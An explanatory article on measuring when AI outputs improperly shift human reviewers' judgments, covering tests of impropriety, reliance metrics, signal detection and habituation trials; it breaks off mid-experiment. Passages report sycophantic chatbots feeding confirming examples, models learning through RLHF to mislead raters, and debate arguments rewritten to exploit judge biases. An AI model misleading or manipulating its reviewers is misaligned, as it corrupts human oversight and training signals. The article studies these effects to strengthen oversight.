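# Detecting when an AI's output has shifted a human reviewer's judgment

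## What counts as an improper shift in a reviewer's judgment

An improper shift is a change in a reviewer's judgment that the AI's output caused and that the evidence in the output did not warrant. Reviewers check AI output for organisations that build or use AI systems. They decide whether an answer, a summary, a piece of code or a proposed action is right, whether it is better than an alternative, or whether it can go ahead. They can usually see the output as they decide, often with further AI output about it, such as a score, a list of flaws or an argument for one verdict. Any of this can change a reviewer's mind, quite often for good reason.

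### Why people review AI outputs, and why they get AI help

Developers use much of this reviewing to train the models themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer then trains the first model to produce responses that the second one scores highly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, that this method is practical because rating a response is easier, faster and cheaper than writing a good one. But if raters consistently make the same mistake, the model earns reward for responses that elicit it.

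Ratings are also used for evaluation, for instance to count a finished model's false statements. People also approve decisions, as when AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, stop to ask permission before some actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that the European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight as a main safeguard, and that overseers are expected under the Act to be able to override a system and to watch for their own tendency to trust it too much.

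Reviewers began using AI help because AI outputs became hard to check. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which an expert lawyer would need a very long time to verify. The lawyer could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI had flagged. In some tasks, AI already checks more accurately than people do. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had human raters and an AI fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters got 75.1% right and the AI got 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of raters was right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. People can therefore still improve the review, provided they keep judging for themselves. Shah and colleagues worry that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation will defer every time,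 so the human review would add nothing.

### Why a changed mind proves nothing

Counting how often reviewers change their verdict after seeing the AI's output doesn't measure improper shifts, because a reviewer who never changed their mind would gain nothing from even a good argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about a scientific or technical development, showed them two AIs arguing over it, and asked again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

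Their experiment used debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs, often copies of the same model, argue for opposing answers and attack each other's claims, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to refute than to defend. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it before deciding. The experimenters assign that answer, typically so that the consultant is wrong half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. Consultancy represents ordinary feedback work, where the rater hears from a single persuasive source and no one argues against it.

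### Five terms for judgment going wrong

Anchoring is when a first number or answer pulls a later judgment towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own earlier estimates did.

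Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. In one experiment, in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right when working alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing wrong AI advice.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A reviewer who knows that the AI is usually right starts out expecting it to be right again and interprets everything else accordingly. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched an AI's answers online and became more confident in them, including the incorrect ones.

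Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results, regardless of their psychological cause. Reviewers over-rely on an AI when they do worse with its help than without it on items it gets wrong, and under-rely when they fail to follow it on items it gets right. Jain and colleagues found both among raters who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning together. These raters did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had misjudged, and they misjudged 14% of the sentences it had judged correctly.

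All five examples look like failures of review, but whether each one involved an improper shift depends on which of three candidate tests one applies.

### The truth test

Under the truth test, a shift is improper if it leads the reviewer away from the correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is a count of such shifts, and so is over-reliance as Jain and colleagues measure it. The test is appealing because nobody has to theorise about what the reviewer ought to have concluded.

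The test needs ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of both the reviewer and the AI. Researchers can arrange this in an experiment, but ordinary review work mostly lacks it, since an organisation that already had the answers would have little reason to pay for the reviews. Ground truth is scarcest for the difficult outputs that led people to bring in AI help.

Better answer keys also won't show whether a reviewer had good reason to change their mind. Suppose an AI shows a reviewer two reputable news reports that happen to repeat the same error. A reviewer who believes them has moved away from the truth for a decent reason. A bad argument for a correct answer can also move a reviewer toward the truth, and the test will pass that shift.

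Jain and colleagues concede that their own measure has a version of this problem. They sort sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, but the AI can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. When they hid the verdict and the reasoning and showed raters only search results and quotations, accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged was 64.0%, against 61.5% for unaided raters. The difference is too small to count as an improvement. Still, the raters may have been responding sensibly to sound quotations that the AI had misread, and a measure that sorts by the AI's verdict can't distinguish that from luck. The problem shrinks over many items, because good evidence leads people to the right answer more often than to the wrong one, but it remains for any single changed verdict.

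### The warrant test

Under the second approach, a shift is improper if the reviewer's judgment moved further than the evidence warrants. The usual benchmark is Bayes' rule, under which belief in a claim should rise according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

An experimenter who draws coloured balls from urns can state those likelihoods, but a reviewer advised by an AI generally doesn't know how often the AI labels wrong things "correct". Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that there is then no unique Bayesian answer without assumptions about how reliable the person believes the AI to be. ("DGP" is the data-generating process, here whatever produces the advice.) They asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, showed them an AI's recommendation, and let them revise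 their judgments, which gave 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the recommendation.

People changed their judgments most when the AI contradicted a strong belief and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The standard model fits this pattern badly, even with allowances for common human distortions, because it predicts relatively small changes near certainty and larger ones for intermediate beliefs. It's hard to say whether the large changes were improper, since someone who is nearly sure might reasonably suspect their own mistake when an AI contradicts them. About half the participants received details of the AI's accuracy and how often it gave each recommendation. They showed the same pattern, so ignorance of those figures cannot fully explain it.

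The pathology result also looks like weaker evidence of an improper shift. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the near-equal weight that experts gave the AI as moderate anchoring, but they also cite a rule of thumb that giving half the weight to well-meant, independent advice is generally rational. Whether the experts gave the AI too much weight depends on how accurate it was compared with them. They gave it more weight under time pressure, when they had some reason to trust their own estimates less.

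Another weakness of the warrant test is that it can clear a reviewer who has been thoroughly misled. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a perfectly rational, unbiased person who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and asks for more data. The chatbot is sycophantic, so it returns examples that fit the hypothesis. The person takes them for a fair sample, updates rationally, and becomes more confident with each example. But the examples add no information about the world, because the hypothesis determined which ones appeared.

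In an experiment testing this idea, 557 people tried to discover a rule behind triples of numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 feels confirmed. When the sequences came from a fixed random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot chose them.

A reviewer faces the same problem when an AI defends its answer with true but hand-picked facts. The reviewer normally cannot see how the AI selected them. If that selection counts as part of the evidence, the facts did not justify any increase in the reviewer's confidence, so the shift was improper.

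### The cause test

The third test uses no benchmark and looks at the cause of the shift. A shift is improper if it was caused by a feature unrelated to correctness, such as fluency, length, order or a label identifying the writer. Researchers can test this by preparing two versions that differ only in that feature and showing each to different people. If the judgments differ, the feature caused the difference. This test needs no answer key, which is a large practical advantage over the truth test.

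Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied debates about detective stories in which two AIs accused different suspects. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in the judge, using anchoring, extra length, professional jargon or logical fallacies. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 participants, each judging one debate, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect individually.

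The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the 8.6-point figure applies to arguments selected for their persuasiveness. The longer speeches also contained an additional supporting reason, which a judge might fairly give some weight.

There is clearer evidence that length alone shifts judgment. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read an AI's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right. Longer explanations raised their confidence but did not improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, which stayed close to chance. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that an assertive tone distorts how people mark errors in AI outputs. Earlier work had found that judges leaned toward whichever debater spoke second, so Carro and colleagues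 had both debaters write at the same time and then swapped their positions. These tendencies also affect training. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects findings that automatic evaluators built to mimic human ratings favour longer responses, and that people prefer responses that agree with them.

Author labels can also shift a reviewer's judgment. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people identical news comments under different author labels. Comments containing a logical fallacy scored 3.35 out of 5 for logical accuracy when labeled as human-written, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written and 2.40 with no label. Sound comments scored about the same whatever the label. The human label therefore made people more lenient toward bad reasoning, while the AI label had almost no such effect, which is not what one would expect from automation bias.

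*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports that readers rated the quality of advice at 3.91 on average when it was labelled as human and 3.60 when it was labelled as AI, even though they rated the advice an AI had actually written above the human advice. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that people also think online content is less accurate when it is labelled as AI-made. An "AI" label can therefore push a reviewer toward wrongly rejecting an output as well as toward wrongly accepting it.

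The weak point of the cause test is the phrase "unrelated to correctness". Longer answers often contain more information, and Shah and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the preference for length. A label is also evidence if the reviewer knows the author's track record. Someone has to decide which features should count, and that decision is open to dispute for any feature less clearly irrelevant than font size.

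The test also works on group averages, so it can show that jargon moves people in general but not that it moved a particular reviewer on a particular item. It misses invented evidence because a fabricated quotation bears directly on correctness, and finding out that the quotation is false takes some ground truth.

### One item, or a change in standards

The shifts described so far affect a reviewer's verdict on one item. The reviewer would have said "wrong" but says "right" after seeing the AI's argument, and their standards may not have changed. A lasting shift changes the standards themselves. The reviewer comes to accept weaker evidence or stops looking for certain errors, even on items where the AI has offered no opinion. Comparing the reviewer's verdicts on a single item before and after they see the AI's argument will not reveal this change, because the "before" verdict already reflects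 the altered standard.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that such change normally results from overseeing AI agents for a long time. People who approve prompt after prompt stop reading them closely and lose skills they no longer practise. Their position paper draws on research into many kinds of automation, and the evidence on agents specifically is still early.

Short experiments give a more mixed picture. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables that an AI had already filled in, and the AI's accuracy on the first three screens had no effect on how they handled the next seven, though seven screens are too few to show what happens over a career. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one claim also improved judgments on related claims. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that was far from statistically significant, though they describe it as a benefit that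 transfers.

Lasting change can also be for the better. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds of the study. By the last round, on sentences where the AI was unsure, raters were less accurate when they saw the AI's full reasoning with its verdicts and confidence than when they worked alone. The same display had been harmless overall when the raters were novices, so a finding about one display may not hold for the same people a few months later.

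### Misleading by design and misleading by habit

An AI may mislead reviewers because someone built or instructed it to, or because ordinary training rewarded whatever reviewers approved and so also taught it persuasive habits. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call the first intended sophistry and the second unintended sophistry. Carro and colleagues call it judge hacking when an AI learns to exploit a judge's biases.

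Why the AI produced the output makes little difference to the reviewer, because all three tests concern what happened to the judgment. It matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to bypass the reviewer and look for deception inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted flaw. It did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary training.

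## How a shift is measured

The effect of exposure is the difference between the decision a reviewer makes with the AI's output in view and the decision the same reviewer would have made without it. Where the item under review is itself an AI's work, "exposure" means whatever the AI adds to it, such as a verdict, a score or an argument for accepting it. Write Y(1) for the reviewer's verdict after seeing that material and Y(0) for the verdict without it, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject":

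effect of exposure = Y(1) − Y(0)

The effect is +1 if the argument turned a rejection into an acceptance, −1 if it did the opposite, and 0 if the reviewer would have decided the same way without it.

When a reviewer judges an item for the first time, only one of the two verdicts in this subtraction can be observed. The reviewer can't unread the argument, and can only guess at its effect before reading it. Asking for verdicts before and after the argument provides both, but the second comes from someone who has already worked through the item and committed to an answer, which isn't how most reviewing happens. Showing the argument to a random half of the reviewers avoids that problem. The difference between the two groups' verdicts estimates the argument's average effect, but it doesn't show which verdicts changed.

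Researchers with enough money can combine these approaches. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Some read the same X-ray under both conditions at least two weeks apart, to give them time to forget it. Others read fifty cases unaided and then again with the AI. The gap seems to have been long enough, because radiologists moved toward the AI's prediction when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Reviewers might take longer to forget a memorable argument than a set of probabilities.

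### How far the judgment moved

If reviewers state probabilities, researchers can measure the change in log-odds toward the AI's answer. Let p₀ be the probability the reviewer gave to the AI's answer before exposure and p₁ the probability afterwards:

shift = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

In log-odds, a reviewer who goes from 50% to 73% has shifted by about 1.0, and one who goes from 95% to 98% by about 0.95, although the first move is nearly eight times as large in percentage points. The log-odds shifts are similar because it takes about the same strength of evidence to produce either, which makes the scale convenient for comparing real reviewers with Bayes' rule. The scale works poorly near 0% and 100%, though. Complete certainty has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to cap it, and a reviewer who carelessly drags a slider from 97% to 99% registers a larger shift than the one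 who went from 50% to 73%.

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

A pathologist who first puts the share of tumour cells at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and a weight of 1 means that the reviewer adopted it outright. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, one particular weight minimises the expected squared error:

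best weight = reviewer's error variance / (reviewer's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the AI and the reviewer are equally accurate, the best weight for the AI's output is 0.5, in line with the rule of thumb that Rosbach and colleagues cited for the pathologists in their study. If the AI's typical error is half the size of the reviewer's, the best weight is 0.8.

The weight of advice is undefined when the reviewer's first estimate matches the AI's, and erratic when the two are close. A reviewer who starts at 58, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and ends at 62 has a weight of 2. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from every reviewer moving halfway to the AI's estimate or from half of them copying it while the rest ignore it. Neither the weight of advice nor the log-odds shift takes the correct answer into account, so both measure movement but not whether the reviewer's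 judgment improved.

### Splitting results by whether the AI was right

Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and reviewers accept or reject each one. They first work unaided and then, in a comparable round, read the AI's argument for each output.

| | Unaided | After reading the AI's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 8 | 13 |
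| Overall accuracy | 72% | 79% |
| False acceptance rate | 40% | 65% |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 35% |

With the arguments, reviewers catch 7 of the 20 errors, down from 12, yet their accuracy rises by seven points. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the arguments help. Accuracy rises because right outputs outnumber wrong ones four to one, so 12 more correct acceptances outweigh 5 more false ones. With the same acceptance rates, accuracy would fall if the AI were right less than 62.5% of the time. A reviewer who accepted every output unread would be 80% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy in either column.

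The arguments prevent 12 wrongful rejections but let 5 more errors through, so they do net harm if a missed error is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. A missed error is surely that harmful when an agent is requesting to delete a database, though it may not be when the error is a clumsy sentence in a summary.

Real experiments can have the same gap between the total and its parts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people follow the AI more, with no sign that people got better at choosing when to follow it.

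Splitting accuracy this way still gives the AI credit for agreement it had nothing to do with. If a reviewer would have accepted a right output anyway, their acceptance isn't evidence of influence. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for an initial decision and count only the cases where the AI's advice contradicts it. They calculate two ratios:

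relative AI reliance = cases where the reviewer switched to the AI's correct answer / all cases where the reviewer was initially wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the reviewer kept their own correct answer / all cases where the reviewer was initially right and the AI was wrong

In the 100-item example, the AI always advises "accept", and the unaided reviewers rejected 20 right outputs and 12 wrong ones. If the arguments only moved verdicts toward acceptance, relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7/12, or about 58%. The totals can't confirm that assumption, because they would be the same if the arguments had turned 15 rejections of right outputs into acceptances and 3 acceptances of right outputs into rejections. Checking it requires a record of each reviewer's verdict on each item, both with and without the arguments.

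Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake and then saw an AI's verdict. For half of them, the display also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. This suggests that highlighting helped people use the advice better, but the researchers had picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, when its accuracy on such reviews was normally 86%. Some participants mostly stuck to their own answers, and this hurt their accuracy much less than it would have with the AI at its usual accuracy.

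Other explanations have moved the ratios in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports higher relative AI reliance when explanations included examples than when they only listed the features behind the AI's answer. But relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation (95% confidence interval), so reporting only the first ratio would have led to recommending the examples.

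Both ratios leave out every case where the AI confirms what the reviewer already thought. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases deliberately, since nobody can tell whether the reviewer relied on the AI or on their own judgment when all the answers agree. But this is a serious omission for review work. In the example, unaided reviewers wrongly accept 8 outputs, and an argument that makes them more certain of those 8 mistakes changes neither ratio.

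### Sensitivity and criterion

After reading the arguments, the reviewers in the example accept more outputs, both right and wrong. They might have become worse at telling the two apart, or just more willing to accept outputs in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two possibilities. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

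The theory assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with an impression of how sound it is. Right outputs make a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong outputs look better than some right ones. The reviewer accepts whatever clears a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong outputs, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If H is the share of right outputs that reviewers accept and F is the false acceptance rate, then:

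d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A c of zero means the reviewer leans neither way. When acceptance is the positive response, a negative c means the reviewer leans toward accepting.

For the unaided reviewers, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a d′ of about 0.93 and a c of about −0.21. After the arguments, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.65) is 0.385, so d′ is about 0.90 and c is about −0.83. The reviewers' ability to tell right from wrong has hardly changed. They have lowered the bar. (With only 20 wrong outputs, each d′ has a standard error of about a third, so a real study would need far more items before anyone could call sensitivity unchanged.)

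The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters because the remedies differ. Reviewers with low sensitivity need better evidence, better tools or more skill, whereas a criterion responds to instructions and incentives, as Wixted (2026) points out in *Signal Detection Theory*. Wixted also shows that accuracy can badly mislead, using two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 84%. The other says "old" much more freely, recognising 98% of the old faces but also claiming to recognise 50% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 74%. Their sensitivity is practically the same, at about 2.

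Paying reviewers for accuracy could make matters worse. At a d′ of 0.93 and with 80% of outputs right, the criterion that maximises accuracy is ln(0.2/0.8)/d′, or about −1.49. A reviewer who adopted it would be right 81% of the time but would catch about 15% of the errors. The arguments in the example moved reviewers only part of the way to that criterion, so moving further would have given more correct verdicts overall.

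These formulas are based on the assumption that impressions of right and wrong outputs follow normal curves of equal width. AI errors may well violate it, since some are obvious and others are convincing. If the widths differ, a change in the criterion alone can look like a change in sensitivity. Researchers can check whether the widths are equal by collecting confidence ratings instead of simple right-or-wrong verdicts.

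*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measures to AI overseers, meaning language models that check another model's work. Five models made 4,551 judgments of restaurant recommendations, checking each against a user's criteria and a set of customer reviews. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion, and when it broke one, the set always included a review that exposed the error. The researchers varied the accompanying account of how the recommending AI had supposedly checked its work, and whether a label on each review named the restaurant it described.

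The statement "I verified every criterion" made some overseers more suspicious. When the reviews had no labels, average accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account of verification to 0.70 with the most elaborate one, and the share of correct recommendations that overseers rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity did not fall (2.42 and 2.68), while the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues count rejection as the positive response, so negative values indicate a bias toward rejection, the opposite of the 100-item example.

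The overseers caught over 99% of errors throughout, which is so close to 100% that d′ and c depend heavily on the statistical correction for extreme values. The plain rejection rates are more reliable, and they differed widely between models. Without labels, the share of correct recommendations that one model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%, while two Claude models changed much less. Labels made wrongful rejections much rarer, but in the three other models the rate still rose as the account grew more elaborate. The errors were always in plain sight, so the experiment didn't test what an elaborate account does when an error is hidden. It also had no human participants, so it is not evidence that people would become more suspicious too.

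### How far a reviewer ought to move

To call a movement too large, one needs a figure for the right size. Bayes' rule supplies it if the reviewer knows how reliable the AI is. Take a question with two possible answers and an AI that picks the right one with probability r, whichever answer is true. Then, for the AI's answer:

warranted log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(r / (1 − r))

If the AI is right 80% of the time, the added term is about 1.39. A reviewer who gave the AI's answer a 50% chance should move to 80%, one who gave it 30% should move to 63%, and one who gave it 10% should move to 31%. So the reviewer should end up favoring the AI's answer unless they started out at least 80% sure it was wrong. The excess is the actual shift minus the warranted shift, and it is negative for a reviewer who moved too little.

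Adding the two terms is valid only if the reviewer's errors and the AI's errors are independent given the true answer. This is a strong assumption, because a misleading document can fool both of them, and a reviewer who learned the subject from the AI's summaries will share its blind spots. When their errors overlap, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes, so a reviewer who follows the formula will be overconfident.

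The formula also assumes that the AI could have advised the other way. In the 100-item example, the AI argued for every output, right or wrong, so the existence of an argument was no evidence that the output was right. A reviewer who knows the 80% record should already have taken it into account, and only the argument's content could justify a further shift. If the content had helped, sensitivity would have risen, but it stayed flat.

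Still, the unaided reviewers may have been too strict. Of the 32 outputs they rejected, 20 were right, so a rejected output was more likely right than wrong. Rejecting such outputs makes sense only if a missed error does more than 20/12 (about 1.7) times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. The arguments may have pushed reviewers toward a more accurate policy without giving them a good reason to adopt it, and whether that counts as improper depends on which of the three tests of impropriety one uses.

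Agarwal and colleagues built a version of the benchmark that allows for shared errors. They describe a radiologist's belief, after seeing the AI's prediction, as a weighted sum:

radiologist's log-odds = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own information)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely its prediction is if the disease is present than if it is absent. A Bayesian radiologist has b and d equal to 1 and calculates that strength given what they already know from the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when b is larger than d, a narrower definition than usual, and automation neglect when b is smaller. They use the term signal dependence neglect for a radiologist's mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist already knows when it isn't.

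In one study, radiologists shifted toward an AI's predictions, but their average performance didn't improve, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Performance rose when the AI was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. The researchers found both automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight, and signal dependence neglect, which means double-counting evidence that the radiologist and the AI share. Automation neglect alone can't produce this pattern, because in the researchers' model a person who makes only that mistake always gains something from the AI. Double-counting can produce it, since the radiologist and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. Performance here means agreement with the averaged opinion of five specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

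*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the common definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Under that definition, a reviewer makes a mistake by following advice that was reasonable to follow but turned out to be wrong. The paper instead defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person's own answer, and calls it excessive only when it exceeds the level that a rational decision-maker would choose with the same information.

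Their framework then splits a reviewer's shortfall into two losses. Let R be the score of the rational decision-maker and B the reviewer's actual score. Let M be the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the reviewer did but picks the best occasions for it. Finally, let Δ be the amount by which R beats the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Then:

reliance loss = (R − M) / Δ

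discrimination loss = (M − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than a rational person would have, but nearly all their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore have barely improved their results. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats each question's outcome as foreseeable, which makes the rational score too high, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

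### When the effect changes with exposure

None of these measures accounts for a reviewer's earlier exposure to the AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines the effect of assistance at a particular point in a sequence of decisions, given the assistance that came before. It compares average outcomes under four histories, in which the reviewer has help at every decision up to and including the current one ("all"), only at the current one ("first"), at every decision before the current one ("withdrawn"), or at none of them ("none"). The last column of the table applies these definitions to invented accuracies for a fiftieth decision, with 75% for "all", 79% for "first", 68% for "withdrawn" and 72% for "none".

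| Effect | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | all − none | +3 points |
| Immediate | first − none | +7 points |
| Habituation | all − first | −4 points |
| Skilling | withdrawn − none | −4 points |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. In this example, an ordinary trial would show a modest benefit of three points, but not that the AI's initial benefit was more than twice as large. The negative skilling effect means that reviewers who lose the AI now do worse than if they had never had it. Of the four effects, the skilling effect comes closest to capturing a lasting change in a reviewer's own standards, because it concerns decisions made without the AI's help.

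The signs of the effects also suggest what to do. If assistance hurts at first and helps later, reviewers need practice before they handle real cases. If it helps at first and the benefit fades, reviewers may have started accepting whatever the AI recommends, or they may have tired of its advice and begun ignoring it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Calculating the effects separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong would also help, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation loses accuracy only on the items the AI got wrong.

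To estimate all four effects, they propose a staggered trial that they call a stepped double wedge. The experimenters randomly assign some reviewers to have the AI throughout and others never to have it. A third group starts without it and gains it at different points, and a fourth starts with it and loses it at different points. At the fiftieth decision, reviewers who have just gained the AI provide the "first" average, and those who have just lost it provide the "withdrawn" average. The other two averages come from reviewers who have had the AI all along and those who have never had it, including any due to switch later.

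Many trials instead decide at random, item by item, whether a reviewer sees the AI's recommendation. This is convenient, but it mixes up the histories. A reviewer who sees the AI on half the items builds up only part of the habit that full deployment would create. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for a simple model of automation bias, in which each past exposure makes a reviewer likelier to agree with the AI. Let r be the AI's accuracy, q the share of items shown with its recommendation, and k the extra agreement that complete habituation would produce. In a long trial, the estimated effect on accuracy is off by:

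error = −(1 − q) × (2r − 1) × k

If the AI is right 80% of the time, half the items are assisted and k is 20 percentage points, the trial understates the gain in overall accuracy by 6 points. On the items the AI gets wrong, r is zero, and the same formula gives an error of +10 points. Reviewers are usually there to catch the AI's mistakes, and the trial would overstate how well they would do this after full deployment by 10 points.

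The staggered design removes this error but needs many more people, because each comparison uses only some of them. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately overall than the item-by-item design once there were about 175 reviewers if habituation was strong (a k of 20 points), or about 3,700 if it was weak (5 points). Few review teams have close to 3,700 reviewers. A team that can't run a trial can still track its acceptance rates on a control chart, though the chart can't distinguish habituation from a change in the difficulty of the items.

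Trials rarely examine whether the effect of an algorithm's assistance changes with repeated exposure or lingers after the assistance ends. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026 and found that only 51 (18.6%) did so, even though every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, with a median of 28 decisions per person. They used an AI tool to find the papers and extract the details, and one person corrected the results.

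The framework doesn't fully fit the review of language model outputs. It assumes an algorithm that stays fixed during the trial and gives a single recommendation, while a chatbot writes free text, responds to each reviewer differently and may adapt to them over time. It also assumes that reviewers don't influence one another, which is unlikely among colleagues who share an office and discuss the same AI. Assigning whole teams to each schedule would address the second problem but require an even larger trial.

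## Recording a reviewer's judgment before and after one AI adviser speaks

The most direct way to detect a shift is to ask for the same judgment twice. The reviewer reads the question, records an answer and the probability that it is right, sees the AI's output, and then answers again. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. People make a yes-or-no prediction about someone from a short profile, rate their confidence, read an AI's prediction and explanation, and then predict and rate again. They also have to identify the features the AI highlighted, which checks that they read the explanation.

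The reviewer can't judge an AI's answer before seeing it, so their first recorded judgment usually has to be their own answer to the question. This is easy when there are two options, but much harder when the output is a thousand lines of code, because the reviewer would have to write some of the code to have anything to compare it with. The experiments therefore mostly use multiple-choice questions.

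### Talking to a model that is right three times in four

In a typical consultancy experiment, anyone who defers to the AI does badly. For their two experiments, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, Recchia and colleagues wanted a more realistic situation, in which reviewers know the AI is usually right and have to notice when it isn't.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants stated a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and stated their probabilities again. They could not look anything up. In a tutorial, the researchers told them that the model was right most of the time and taught them ways to cross-examine it, such as restarting the conversation to see whether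 it contradicted itself. The researchers had asked the model every question directly beforehand, and chose each person's four so that exactly three of the model's answers were right.

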